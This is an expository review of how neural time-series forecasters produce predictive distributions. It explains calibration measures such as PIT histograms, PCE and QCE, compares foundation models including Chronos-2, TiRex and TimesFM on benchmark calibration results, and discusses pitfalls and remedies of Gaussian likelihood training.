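# Uncertainty estimation in neural time-series forecasters: how predictive distributions are made, how well calibrated they are, and where they fail

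## What a probabilistic forecast is

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity use or a shop's daily sales. A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the values that could occur. Statisticians and weather forecasters worked out most of the theory. Neural networks, which fit large numbers of adjustable parameters to example data, now usually return such distributions too. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists decisions that need more than one number: hospitals plan beds for a bad week as well as an average one, grid operators hold reserves against a shortfall, and financial risk managers look at extreme losses.

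A shop ordering ice cream for Saturday needs more than a point forecast. Suppose the forecast is 100 tubs, each tub left over costs the shop 10 cents, and each tub it runs short costs 90 cents in lost profit. An extra tub loses 10 cents if it goes unsold and saves 90 cents if it sells, so the best order is the one that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. The point forecast alone is not enough to work out that order. In general, the right probability is the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the two costs, both per unit. A buyer of next-day electricity faces the same calculation with other prices, and two buyers with identical point forecasts can rightly buy different amounts.

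### Quantiles, context and covariates

A quantile forecast is the value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, called its level. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval. For example, the interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles should contain the outcome 80% of the time. That 80% is the interval's nominal level, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside it.

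A forecast's cutoff is the last moment at which the forecaster has observations of the series. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as everything observed up to the cutoff and the horizon as the steps after it that the model must predict. The series to forecast is the target, and other series that carry information about it are exogenous variables, or covariates. A past-only covariate, such as the number of customers who walked in, is known only up to the cutoff. A known-future covariate, such as a holiday calendar or a promotion schedule, is also known over the horizon.

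*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) uses ice cream sales to show how known-future covariates change a forecast. Given only past sales, the network repeats the weekly pattern. Given the planned promotions as well, the same network predicts about 20% more sales on each promotion day. The paper also counts weather forecasts as known-future covariates, although they are themselves uncertain.

Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, write the whole task as one conditional distribution:

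P(targets over the horizon | past targets, past-only covariates up to the cutoff, known-future covariates to the end of the horizon)

The bar means "given". It matters for judging a forecast because the right spread depends on the information the forecaster has. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) shows a store whose sales drop to zero during a long closure. Without further information, the network returns wide intervals, since sales might resume at any time. With a covariate marking the days the store is open, the intervals stay narrow through the closure and the forecast rises at the reopening. Both forecasts may be correct given the information behind them.

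### Noise and ignorance

Some of the spread in a predictive distribution comes from noise in the data, such as customers coming or staying away for unrecorded reasons. Even a perfect model could not remove this aleatoric uncertainty. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing which parameters or model structure fit the series, and more data would reduce it. The two kinds cannot be separated from the width of a single predictive distribution alone.

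Two examples from Ansari and colleagues hint at the division. Their network's flow forecasts for a German river had wide intervals, which narrowed after further training on German river data. The lost width mostly reflected ignorance about how rivers turn rain into flow. In a retail example, they supplied a schedule in which the promotion never ended, a situation absent from the history, and the intervals widened sharply. They interpreted this as epistemic uncertainty. The intervals should widen in this case, but there are no sales figures for the hypothetical schedule, so the example cannot show whether they widened by the right amount.

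### Time-series foundation models

For decades forecasters fitted a separate model to each dataset and refitted it when conditions changed. Developers of a time-series foundation model instead train it first on a large, mixed collection of series, as the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains. The model then forecasts a new series from the history a user supplies, without re-estimating its parameters, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The review reports that on a snapshot of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, each of three zero-shot models had a lower quantile error than every statistical or neural baseline listed.

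Five model families stand for the current state of the field:

| Model | Developer | Publication | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | October 2026, extending a 2025 report | 120 million |
| t0 | The Forecasting Company | September 2026 | 102 million (alpha), 256 million (beta) |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | August 2026 | 330 million |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI and JKU Linz | July 2026 | 38 million for one series, 83 million for several |
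| Toto 2.0 | Datadog | June 2026 | five sizes, 4 million to 2.5 billion |

TiRex-2 is a recurrent network, which updates a compact internal state as each new block of data arrives. The other four are transformers, the architecture behind language models, which compare all parts of the context with one another. All five return quantiles, though networks can also return the parameters of a distribution or random samples from it. Developers' rankings depend on which models they choose to compare. Jain and Sen rank TimesFM-3 first among pretrained models on three benchmarks, in a comparison that includes Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0. Meyer and colleagues rank the larger t0 model third on GIFT-Eval, within 4.0% of the best zero-shot model.

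### Calibration and sharpness

One outcome rarely proves a predictive distribution wrong, because almost any value has some probability under it. Judging the distributions therefore takes many forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over a long run, for example, 90% of outcomes should fall below their predicted 0.9 quantiles. Sharpness is the narrowness of the distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, combined the two in a principle that the field still follows, "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration".

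Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. Each day, it draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ stands for everything that today's observations reveal about tomorrow. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

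Over 10,000 days the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%. Both pass. But the ideal intervals were 3.29 wide and the others 4.65. (The ideal intervals do not shrink to nothing, because the day's own noise remains.)

The climatological interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33 every day. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when μ is 0 but only 63% of the time when μ is 2. Over all days the excess and shortfall in coverage cancel, so the forecast is calibrated on average but not conditionally, meaning within each kind of day. It is nearly useless for decisions, because a shop that relied on it would place the same order every day, promotion or not, and could have worked out that order from its old sales records. If the simulated outcomes were demand and the shop paid the ice-cream prices, its average cost would be 41% higher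 than with the ideal forecast.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that sharpness subject to calibration always leads to the ideal forecast. They also built a counterexample for the weakest sense of calibration, correct coverage on average. Their forecaster meets that condition, yet its distributions have a smaller total variance than the true ones because it is overconfident on one kind of occasion and too cautious on another. Correct average coverage therefore does not rule out a forecast that is too sharp. The note *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) proved a weak form of the conjecture.

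A forecaster meets the stricter condition of autocalibration if, whenever it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have that distribution. For such forecasters, minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising sharpness, according to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020). The climatological forecaster is also autocalibrated, so it ranks below the ideal forecaster only because it is less sharp.

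### Pinball loss, CRPS and proper scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, which makes it possible to rank forecasters and to train networks. For a single quantile the usual choice is the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for level τ and y is the outcome, then

- loss = τ × (y − q) when y is at or above q
- loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below q

This loss is the shop's cost of ordering too few or too many tubs. Suppose the 0.9 quantile is 120 tubs and the shop orders that many. If demand is 130, the shop is 10 tubs short and the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If demand is 100, it has 20 tubs left over and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

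Training adjusts the forecast using the slope of the loss. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toto 2.0* that this slope depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast, not on the size of the miss. At level 0.9, each outcome above the forecast pushes it up with weight 0.9, and each outcome below pushes it down with weight 0.1, so the pushes balance when nine outcomes in ten fall below the forecast. Toto 2.0 averages the loss over nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and TiRex-2 trains on the same kind of average.

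The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution. Let F(z) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. At every threshold z, the forecast states a probability that the outcome will not exceed z, and afterwards the answer is simply yes or no. The score adds up the squared gaps between the two. An equivalent form is E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast lies from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the spread that the forecast admitted. For a point forecast the second term vanishes and the CRPS becomes the absolute error, so one scale serves both kinds of forecast. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels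 between 0 and 1.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed formula for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a normal forecast, where lower is better. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 0, the score is 2/√(2π) − 1/√π = 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. It is above zero even though the outcome is at the forecast's centre, because the forecast spreads its probability over other values. Halving the standard deviation halves the score to 0.117. But if the outcome is 2, the narrower forecast does worse, scoring 1.72 against 1.45 for the standard normal.

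A score should give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. It is proper if the expected penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The CRPS is proper. For example, when outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for a forecast of that distribution, 0.610 for a normal forecast with the same mean and half the standard deviation, 0.656 for one with twice the standard deviation, and 0.798 for a point forecast at 0.

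A score can look reasonable and still favour forecasts that understate uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one such criterion, which statisticians had used to choose between models. It adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance, and lower values are better. In the same standard normal case, an honest forecast scores 1 + 1 = 2 on average, while a forecast with the same mean and zero variance scores only 1. Their paper treats scores as rewards, so its signs are the reverse of those in most later work, which treats scores as penalties, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

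In the 2007 simulation, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one, so the score distinguishes two forecasters with nearly identical coverage. Meteorologists often convert such numbers into a skill score, the fraction of a reference forecast's penalty that a better forecast removes. With the climatological forecast as the reference, its skill is 0 and the ideal forecaster's is only 0.28, because a skill of 1 would require knowing each outcome in advance. A low skill score can therefore result from a noisy series as well as from a poor model.

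The CRPS also cannot show whether a poor score came from miscalibration or from vagueness. Calibration has to be measured separately, for instance by the gap between each quantile level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile. The choice of levels limits this measurement. A network that returns only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 provides an 80% interval but no 95% interval, and does not show how far the worst tenth of cases might go. Chronos-2 includes levels 0.01 and 0.99 for that reason.

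## How calibration is measured and what current models score

### The PIT histogram

Most calibration checks begin with where each outcome landed within its own forecast. In the notation of the CRPS formula, where F(z) is the forecast's probability of an outcome of z or less, the probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is

u = F(y)

If the ice cream shop's forecast gave a 70% chance of demand being 110 tubs or less, and demand was exactly 110, the PIT value is 0.7. Forecasts for different days can have different centres and shapes, but their PIT values all lie between 0 and 1, so they fit in one histogram. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram is flat, because a tenth of the outcomes should land in each tenth of their predicted distributions. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) traces this criterion to a 1984 paper by Dawid and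 the histogram's popularity to a 1998 paper by Diebold and colleagues. The histogram is flat exactly when outcomes fall at or below every quantile at its stated rate (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023, *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*).

The shape of the histogram shows how a forecast is miscalibrated. Distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape because many outcomes fall in their extreme tails, and those that are too wide produce a hump. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) illustrates both with normal forecasts whose correct standard deviation is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.75, about 17% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, and with 1.25 only about 5% do. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that a systematic bias tilts the histogram to one side. If a shop's forecasts are always too low, its PIT values cluster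 near 1.

If a network returns only nine quantiles, we know only which of ten bands the outcome fell in, not its exact position, so the PIT histogram has only ten bars. When a value such as zero sales occurs often, F jumps there and the PIT has no single value. Gneiting and Resin's definition sets the PIT to a random number within the jump, which keeps the histogram flat for a correct forecast.

Forecasts can be wrong and still produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and Resin describe a forecaster who each day puts half the probability on the correct normal distribution and half on a copy shifted up or down at random by a fixed distance. The forecast is wrong every day, but the upward and downward errors balance, so the histogram is flat.

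### Probabilistic and centred calibration error

Comparing many models requires a number instead of a picture. The usual choice is the probabilistic calibration error:

PCE = average over levels q of | q − share of outcomes at or below the predicted q-quantile |

With the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the PCE is 0 for perfect agreement and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all the predicted quantiles. In *Beyond Accuracy* (ICLR 2026), Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) offer a loose scale on which values below 0.05 are much better than values above 0.15. An error of 0.05 still matters to a user. If a shop orders up to a predicted 0.9 quantile that covers only 85% of outcomes, it runs short on 15% of days instead of 10%.

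Even a perfect forecaster has a positive PCE, because observed shares fluctuate by chance. Its PCE would average about 0.034 with 100 independent outcomes and about 0.003 with 10,000. Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore plot each network's PCE beside that of a simulated, perfectly calibrated model. They also note that some papers square the gaps before averaging, so PCE values from different papers are not always comparable.

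The absolute value in the PCE discards the direction of the error. Adler and colleagues add a centred calibration error, which keeps it:

CCE = average over levels s of ( s − share of outcomes inside the central interval with nominal level s )

CCE uses the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% prediction intervals. A positive CCE means the intervals contain too few outcomes, so the model is overconfident, and a negative CCE means it is underconfident.

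The two measures can give different results. Suppose 15% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile and 95% fall below the predicted 0.9 quantile. The 80% interval between them contains exactly 80% of outcomes, so it adds nothing to the CCE. But both quantiles are too high, each with 5 percentage points too many outcomes below it, and this increases the PCE. Any report that gives only interval coverage can miss the same error.

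### Why quantile loss and CRPS do not isolate calibration

Benchmarks usually rank forecasters by CRPS or by weighted quantile loss (WQL), which is the pinball loss summed over several levels and divided by the total size of the target values. Both are sound for ranking forecasts overall, but neither isolates calibration. Gneiting and Resin show why by writing the average score as

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

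Uncertainty is the score of the climatological forecast. Discrimination is how much the forecasts, once recalibrated, improve on that score by varying with the circumstances. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. A forecaster with a large miscalibration term can therefore match the overall score of a calibrated one by discriminating better.

Two normal forecasts can have the same expected CRPS even when one is much worse calibrated, if that one uses better information. Suppose the first forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it states 2. Its expected CRPS is 0.656. The second forecaster has less information, so its errors have a standard deviation of 1.16, which it states correctly. Its expected CRPS is also 0.656. But the first forecaster's 80% intervals contain 99% of outcomes and its PCE is 0.11, while the second's PCE is 0.

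Adler and colleagues found such a case in real glucose readings, taken every five minutes from 16 people. They compared foundation models with ARIMA, a classical statistical method that forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. TiRex, the predecessor of TiRex-2, had the lowest WQL of the foundation models.

| Glucose data | TiRex | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| WQL (lower is better) | 56.56 | 56.26 |
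| PCE (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.141 |
| CCE (0 is best) | −0.027 | −0.280 |
| Interval width, relative to the spread of the data | 0.91 | 1.97 |

ARIMA ranks first of the seven models on quantile loss (WQL) but last on PCE. Its WQL is only half a percent lower than TiRex's, while its PCE is more than four times as high. Its intervals were about twice as wide as TiRex's, and the four intervals that should have contained 50% of outcomes on average contained 78%. Adler and colleagues also found that WQL closely tracked the error of the median forecast across series, so a good WQL is often mostly a sign of an accurate median.

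Training a model to minimize pinball loss can worsen its calibration. Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, proved that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, some other model has a lower pinball loss on that dataset and worse calibration. In the extreme case, a model that places all its quantiles exactly on each outcome has zero loss, but 100% of outcomes fall at or below its 0.1 quantile, instead of 10%. In their experiment on synthetic data, a flexible network's loss on held-out data kept falling while its calibration got worse and its distributions became narrower than the true noise.

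The proof concerns finite data. With unlimited data, the pinball loss is lowest at the true quantiles, which are calibrated. Foundation models train on very large collections of series, so their risk of miscalibration should be smaller. Adler and colleagues suggest that training on this loss is why these models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models.

The PCE has the opposite weakness, since it ignores whether a forecast is informative. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) shows that, for a network that locates objects in images, replacing the uncertainty estimates with random numbers and then applying a standard correction produced almost perfect calibration on average.

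### Errors that cancel

A forecast usually covers many steps, and a single average over all of them can hide errors that point in opposite directions. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study from November, sets out a hierarchy of measures that remove this cancellation in stages. Let c(h, q) be the share of outcomes at step h that fall at or below the predicted q-quantile. Then

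- pooled PCE = average over q of | (average over h of c(h, q)) − q |
- horizon-wise PCE = average over q and h of | c(h, q) − q |
- quantile-conditioned error (QCE) = average over q, h and forecasts of | c(h, q, v) − q |

where c(h, q, v) is the share among only those forecasts whose predicted q-quantile has the value v. The QCE thus asks whether a model's 0.9 quantile covers 90% of outcomes when the quantile is high and also when it is low.

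Suppose a network's 0.9 quantile covers 97% of outcomes at step 1 and 83% at step 8. Pooled over those two steps, coverage is 90% and the error is 0, but the horizon-wise error is 0.07 because coverage is off by 0.07 at each step. A shop that ordered up to this quantile would order too much for tomorrow, and would run short on 17% of days instead of 10% when it ordered eight days ahead.

Now suppose the 83% coverage at step 8 is the average of two equally common cases. Coverage is 93% when the predicted quantile is low and 73% when it is high. The errors are 0.03 and 0.17, which average 0.10. If coverage at step 1 is 97% in both cases, the QCE is (0.07 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.085.

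Pooled PCE is never larger than horizon-wise PCE, which is never larger than QCE, because each measure takes the absolute value at an earlier stage than the one before it, and the absolute value of an average cannot exceed the average of the absolute values. The differences between the measures are also useful. The horizon gap is the horizon-wise PCE minus the pooled PCE, and the conditioning gap is the QCE minus the horizon-wise PCE.

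A QCE of zero would not guarantee autocalibration, because the QCE is computed for one predicted quantile at a time. Gneiting and Resin call a QCE of zero conditional exceedance probability calibration, and rank it between autocalibration and a flat PIT histogram in strength.

To estimate the QCE, the researchers sorted the forecasts at each step and level by predicted quantile and fitted a curve for the chance that the outcome falls below that quantile. They constrained the curve never to decrease, which avoids having to choose groups by hand but misses patterns in which coverage falls as the prediction rises. A fitted curve also shows some pattern even in pure noise, so they shuffled the coverage records among series 999 times, recomputed the gap each time, and subtracted the average of these gaps from the observed one.

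Frequent repeated values also distort measured coverage. Solar power is always zero at night, so a perfect forecast sets every quantile to zero, and its 0.1 quantile covers 100% of outcomes instead of 10%. In four of the study's dataset configurations, a single number makes up more than 40% of the values. The finding of conditional errors does not depend on such data, since leaving out every configuration with more than 5% of its values at one number lowers the average conditioning gap only from 0.035 to 0.033.

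### Five foundation models against two baselines

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, all of which predict quantiles directly. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset. The six datasets cover online reviews per hour, shop sales per day, glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, reported crimes in New York per day, and US patent filings per month. Each forecast ran 64 steps ahead, and the foundation models received no training on the test datasets for the study. (Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had seen the sales data in their original training.)

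| PCE | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Glucose | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The foundation models scored near or below 0.05 on five of the six datasets, and none of them was consistently best. All seven models did poorly on Patents, where they were overconfident. The forecasts there cover 64 monthly steps, more than five years, and the series show little linear dependence on anything but the last month or two.

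Elsewhere, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Their CCE ranged from −0.061 to 0.105, and both extremes came from the small heart-rate dataset. Adler and colleagues found the same when they fitted other flexible output heads to the same networks. However, networks were overconfident when they made 256-step forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in.

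The comparison with ARIMA deserves less weight than the foundation models' low PCE on five datasets, which does not depend on the baseline. As a control, Adler and colleagues generated random noise with a fixed spread, which ARIMA can in principle forecast perfectly. ARIMA's median forecast was as good as any, but its intervals were twice as wide as they should have been, and its PCE was 0.122, against 0.012 or less for the foundation models. Estimating a fixed spread is easy, so the wide intervals probably come from how the study set ARIMA up, not from a weakness of the method. ARIMA's underconfidence on the real datasets may have the same cause.

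### Fourteen models on 55 dataset configurations

The November 2026 study is broader, covering 14 foundation models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval's short-term tasks. It uses the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows seven of the models, with errors averaged over the configurations.

| Model | Form of its output | Pooled PCE | Horizon-wise PCE | QCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | mixture of distributions | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
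| TiRex | quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | probabilities of value ranges | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial-Base | sampled paths | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Moirai-Large has the lowest pooled error of all 14 models and Sundial the highest. Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes, so 60% fell outside them instead of the expected 20%. Sampling too few paths cannot explain this, because increasing the number from 100 to 500 hardly changed the error.

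Horizon-wise error exceeded pooled error in 98% of the model and dataset pairs, by 40% on average. Part of that difference is noise, since each step has fewer outcomes than the whole horizon. But in the 686 pairs the researchers could test, 82% of the horizon gaps and 65% of the conditioning gaps were larger than chance would explain at the 5% level. The QCE column needs more caution because correcting for noise cuts the conditioning gap from 0.037 to 0.017 for TiRex and from 0.024 to 0.006 for TimesFM-2.5.

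In some cases, a good average hides large errors. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled PCE of 0.008, which looks almost perfect, but its horizon-wise PCE was 0.098. Coverage varied with the time of day being forecast and was off by up to 38 percentage points at some hours.

Errors can also cancel between high and low predictions. The same model had a pooled PCE of 0.015 on hourly air pollution, but 26% of outcomes fell below its predicted 0.1 quantile in the fifth of cases where that quantile was highest, and only 2% did in the fifth where it was lowest. Chronos-T5-Small had a pooled PCE of 0.031 on five-minute Seattle traffic speeds, but 29% of speeds exceeded its predicted 0.9 quantile in the fifth of cases where that quantile was lowest, which means congestion, and 4% did in the fifth where it was highest.

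Both models' forecasts were too extreme. When Moirai-Small predicted a pollution peak, the air was often cleaner than its predicted range, and when Chronos-T5-Small predicted a traffic jam, traffic often moved faster than its predicted range. A city that based pollution warnings on such forecasts would overstate the danger on the days when the warnings matter.

### How both studies can be right

Adler and colleagues conclude that foundation models tend to be well calibrated, while the November study concludes that miscalibration is widespread. Their measurements hardly conflict, however. Two models, TiRex and Chronos-Bolt-Base, appear in both studies. In Adler and colleagues' results, the average PCE over the six datasets, including patents, is 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt. In the November study, the pooled errors on the 55 configurations are 0.050 and 0.051. The models look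 well calibrated on the six datasets because five of the datasets are easy and produce small errors, and because the baselines used for comparison are poor.

The choice of models also explains part of the difference. Adler and colleagues tested only networks that predict quantiles directly, while the worst scores in the later study came from Sundial and the two Chronos-T5 models, which forecast by sampling. The studies also apply different standards. Adler and colleagues asked whether foundation models are better calibrated than older methods, and measured pooled error. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also tests whether the probabilities hold at each step and at each predicted level, and a model can do well on the pooled measure but badly on these. A pooled error of about 0.05 is therefore a fair estimate for a good quantile network on ordinary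 data, but a user who cares about one step or one kind of day should expect a larger error.

Neither study covers t0, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 or Toto 2.0. Meyer and colleagues report interval coverage for the smaller t0 model on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. Its 80% intervals contained 78.4% of outcomes with all forecast steps weighted equally and 77.7% with all datasets weighted equally. On a 12-task subset, coverage was 79.8% for t0, 79.4% for TiRex, 78.3% for Toto and 74.4% for Chronos-2. The developers of t0 chose the subset and ran the test themselves, but the low figure for Chronos-2 agrees with its higher pooled error in the November study. These coverage figures also pool all forecast steps, so errors at different steps can cancel out.

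An outside company, Macrocosm, tested newer networks on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. The 80% intervals covered 82% of prices for TimesFM-3, 76% for TiRex-2, 75% for Chronos-2 and the larger t0 model, and 74% for the smaller one. The two t0 models covered some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes, where a wrong interval costs a trader the most.

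## Networks that predict the parameters of a distribution

The oldest way to get a predictive distribution from a neural network is to choose a family of distributions in advance and train the network to output its parameters. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution, these are the mean and variance. The last part of the network, called the output head, computes both from the network's internal state. Nix and Weigend proposed this design in 1994. It allows the spread to differ from one forecast to the next, which suits data whose noise varies with the circumstances (heteroscedastic data).

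### DeepAR

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, brought the design to large collections of time series. Working at Amazon, they trained one recurrent network on many related series, such as the sales of thousands of products, instead of fitting a model to each. At every time step t the network goes through three operations:

1. It reads the previous value of the series, y(t−1), and the covariates for step t, such as the day of the week.
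2. It combines them with its previous state to compute a new state h(t), a list of numbers that summarises the series so far.
3. The output head turns h(t) into a mean, μ = a·h(t) + b, and a standard deviation, σ = log(1 + exp(c·h(t) + d)), where a, b, c and d are learned weights. The second formula keeps σ above zero.

Training adjusts the weights to raise the log probability density that the predicted distributions give to the actual values y(t), summed over all steps and series. This is called maximum likelihood. Because the series differ greatly in size, the network also divides each one by its average level and then rescales the outputs to match.

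After the cutoff, DeepAR has no observed previous value to use as input, so it draws a random value from the distribution it predicts for the first future step, uses that value as input for the next step, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. If it draws 140 tubs of ice cream for Saturday, it forecasts Sunday as though the shop had sold 140. Each pass produces one possible future, and many passes give quantiles for each step. They also give quantiles for totals such as the week's sales, which separate forecasts for each day cannot provide.

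Several foundation models kept the trained distribution head. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) lists the distributions they use. Lag-Llama, an early foundation model, outputs a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The first Moirai outputs a weighted mixture of distributions from four families, and the paper's own model, Toto 1.0, outputs a mixture of 24 Student-t distributions. Moirai 2.0 and Toto 2.0 return quantiles instead.

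### The Gaussian likelihood and its gradients

The density of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v at the outcome y is exp(−(y − μ)²/(2v)) / √(2πv). Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss that training minimises:

loss = ½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v) + constant

A larger variance makes a miss cheaper through the second term but costs more through the first. Training follows the slopes of this loss:

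- slope with respect to the mean = (μ − y) / v
- slope with respect to the variance = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

The second slope is zero when the variance equals the squared error, so over many similar cases the predicted variance settles at their average squared error. No training example includes the correct variance. The network learns it only from the size of its own errors, as the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

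Training can neglect poorly predicted cases because the slope for the mean is divided by the predicted variance. Suppose the forecast misses by 10. At a variance of 1, the slope for the mean has size 10 and the loss, without its constant, is 50. Raising the variance to 100 cuts the loss to 2.8 without improving the mean. The slope for the mean is then only 0.1, and the slope for the variance is zero. With the variance still at 100, moving the mean exactly onto the outcome would lower the loss only from 2.8 to 2.3. A well-fitted case with an error of 0.1 and a matching variance of 0.01 has a slope of 10 for the mean, so it affects the shared weights a hundred times more strongly even though its error is a hundred times smaller.

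Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that training with a Gaussian likelihood can stall learning. They trained a network on a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error as the loss, the network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, it still had not fitted the curve after 10 million. It first learned roughly a straight line and a variance that matched the errors. Then it fitted one part of the curve, the variance there shrank, and that part dominated the updates. Cases in the unfitted region ended up with about a hundredth of the weight they would have had if all cases counted equally.

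In one robotics dataset, the cases the network treated as noise mattered most because they recorded physical interactions between objects. A sales network could make the same mistake if it assigned promotion days a high variance before learning how promotions affect sales. Its intervals on those days would be much wider than necessary, but they could still pass a calibration check because the variance would match the network's errors.

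A network with enough capacity can fail in the opposite direction. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes how this happens when the network fits every training value exactly, including the noise. The errors go to zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted variance v becomes 1/(2v), which is always positive and grows as v shrinks. Training therefore pushes the variance towards zero, and the intervals are far too narrow on new data. The paper proposes fitting the variance on data not used to fit the mean.

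### Remedies and their costs

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's loss by v^β, where β is between 0 and 1, and treat that factor as a constant when computing slopes. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean μ becomes (μ − y) / v^(1−β). The table gives its size for the two cases above.

| Case | β = 0 (ordinary likelihood) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error 10, variance 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
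| Error 0.1, variance 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

At β = 1, the mean is fitted as it would be under squared error. The recommended value is 0.5. On a task of predicting how a pushed object slides, β = 0.5 cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as squared error alone (0.0068). The drawback is that β weakens the division by the variance for noisy and badly fitted cases alike, although that division is the right weighting when the variance reflects noise that no model could remove. Losses built on the Student-t distribution generally reached better likelihoods than the β-weighted loss, though with less accurate means.

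*Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) added a scale output to three existing forecasting networks and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. The Gaussian version was trained with the β-weighted loss at β = 0.5, and the Laplace version, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, with an ordinary likelihood. Point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, depending on the network. Predicting the spread can therefore improve the mean. The study did not test the ordinary Gaussian likelihood, so its results do not show whether that loss harms the mean.

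Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and completely removed the variance's influence on the mean. They trained the mean with the slope of squared error, μ − y, and blocked the variance loss from updating any layers that the two outputs share. They proved that the mean then gets exactly the same updates as in a network without a variance output. But this guarantee also rules out gains like Cataldo's. The shared layers also learn only what helps the mean, so a signal that predicts the spread but not the level, such as recent volatility in a price, may never reach the variance output.

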